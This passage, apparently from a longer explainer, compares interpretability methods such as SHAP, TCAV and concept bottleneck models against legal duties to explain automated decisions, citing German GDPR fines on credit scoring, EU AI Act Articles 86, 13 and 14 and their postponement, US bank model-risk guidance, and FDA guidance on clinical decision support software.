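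The concept bottleneck does better, because it gives reasons in ordinary words and its prediction depends on them. To satisfy the Court, the bank would also have to say which data led to the "unstable income" rating. Leakage could cause a more serious problem, because if the rating also carried information about her neighbourhood, the bank's stated reason would not quite be the factor it used.

Concepts add little for ordinary loan data, because a column called "missed payments" already has a name that people understand. They would be more useful if the network read thousands of individual bank transactions. A list of scores for every transaction would not be concise, but "irregular salary payments" might summarise the ones that mattered. That would be a good reason for a lender to try concept methods, though it could also calculate the regularity of salary payments beforehand and give the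 model that figure as an input.

### What regulators have punished

Two German fines show how basic the failures to explain decisions have been so far. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. The bank's software had refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit history and a high income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring procedure in general terms without addressing his case, the law firm MTR Legal reports in *Bank fined for GDPR breach*. The authority found that the bank should have told him the main reasons for the refusal.

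Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 in September 2025. That company had also rejected credit card applications automatically, including some from people with good credit, and answered applicants' questions with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

Both fines punished companies for failing to give individual reasons. A competent attribution, or even an honest letter based on one more run of the model, might have avoided that part of the violation. In public cases, no regulator appears to have fined a company because its SHAP scores were unfaithful, or told one to use concept methods. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes closest, because the customer's information seemed to contradict the decision.

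### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions made using the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those for credit assessment. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes. In the loan example, the bank could describe how its staff used the score and add the main reasons from an attribution. A TCAV score for the whole class would again give too little information about the individual.

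Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who work with a system. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets human supervisors interpret the output correctly, taking into account factors such as the available interpretation tools. This mention of tools is the closest the act comes to requiring interpretability software. A concept score could help a supervisor understand an image classifier, but clear instructions and well-tested confidence levels might be enough without one.

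These two articles don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The amended Article 113 postpones the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Medical devices belong to the second group, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Once finished, the standards could still make particular methods more attractive, for example if using them counted as evidence of compliance.

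The Omnibus did not change Article 86, so its starting date remained 2 August 2026. But the article may have had little effect so far, because the EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The act also covers a high-risk system that was in use before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the act would let a private lender install a credit model in 2026, leave its design alone and never have to explain a decision under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Until then, the GDPR remains the more useful law for someone refused by a fully automated system.

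The approach of these duties also didn't persuade Google to keep Vertex Explainable AI.

### Models inside banks

Banks also have to understand their models for their own protection. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It recommends review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the authority to get a model changed. Developers therefore have to explain the model to colleagues rather than to customers.

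The guidance lists "interpretability measures" as one way to check a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate. Attribution and concept scores could both qualify. But the same sentence lists comparison with other models as an alternative, so a bank could follow the guidance without using either kind of score. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, and may then be unable to use TCAV, but it can still use SHAP or LIME.

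The guidance puts little pressure on banks in any case. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems for which researchers have built most of the recent tools. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including generative AI and agents. As part of the same reform, regulators withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

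### Medical software

American medical law gives developers an incentive to explain some of their software, but not the software that seems best suited to concept methods. A program that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, and so isn't regulated as one, if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves and need not rely mainly on the software.

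The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how to meet this condition. It recommends a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, all of which good documentation can supply. The software should also give relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data, and the FDA adds that seeing how the logic applied to that patient helps clinicians. An attribution or a set of concept values could show this, but so could a note that the patient meets three criteria in a clinical guideline.

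Another condition excludes any software that analyses medical images, however well its output is explained. The retinopathy network that Kim and colleagues tested with TCAV and the knee X-ray bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues would both count as devices. The FDA is more lenient towards software that works from a radiologist's own findings and suggests a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the result. The knee model would come closer to this if a radiologist rated the bone spurs in place of its first stage, and its second stage followed clinical guidelines instead of weights learned from data.

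Explanations don't help with urgent decisions either, because the FDA assumes that clinicians have too little time to review the reasons and are more likely to follow the software uncritically. For other software, it notes that developers may need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the recommendations independently. Few papers on explainable AI include tests with people, so a developer who wants to rely on a published concept method would probably have to run such a test first.
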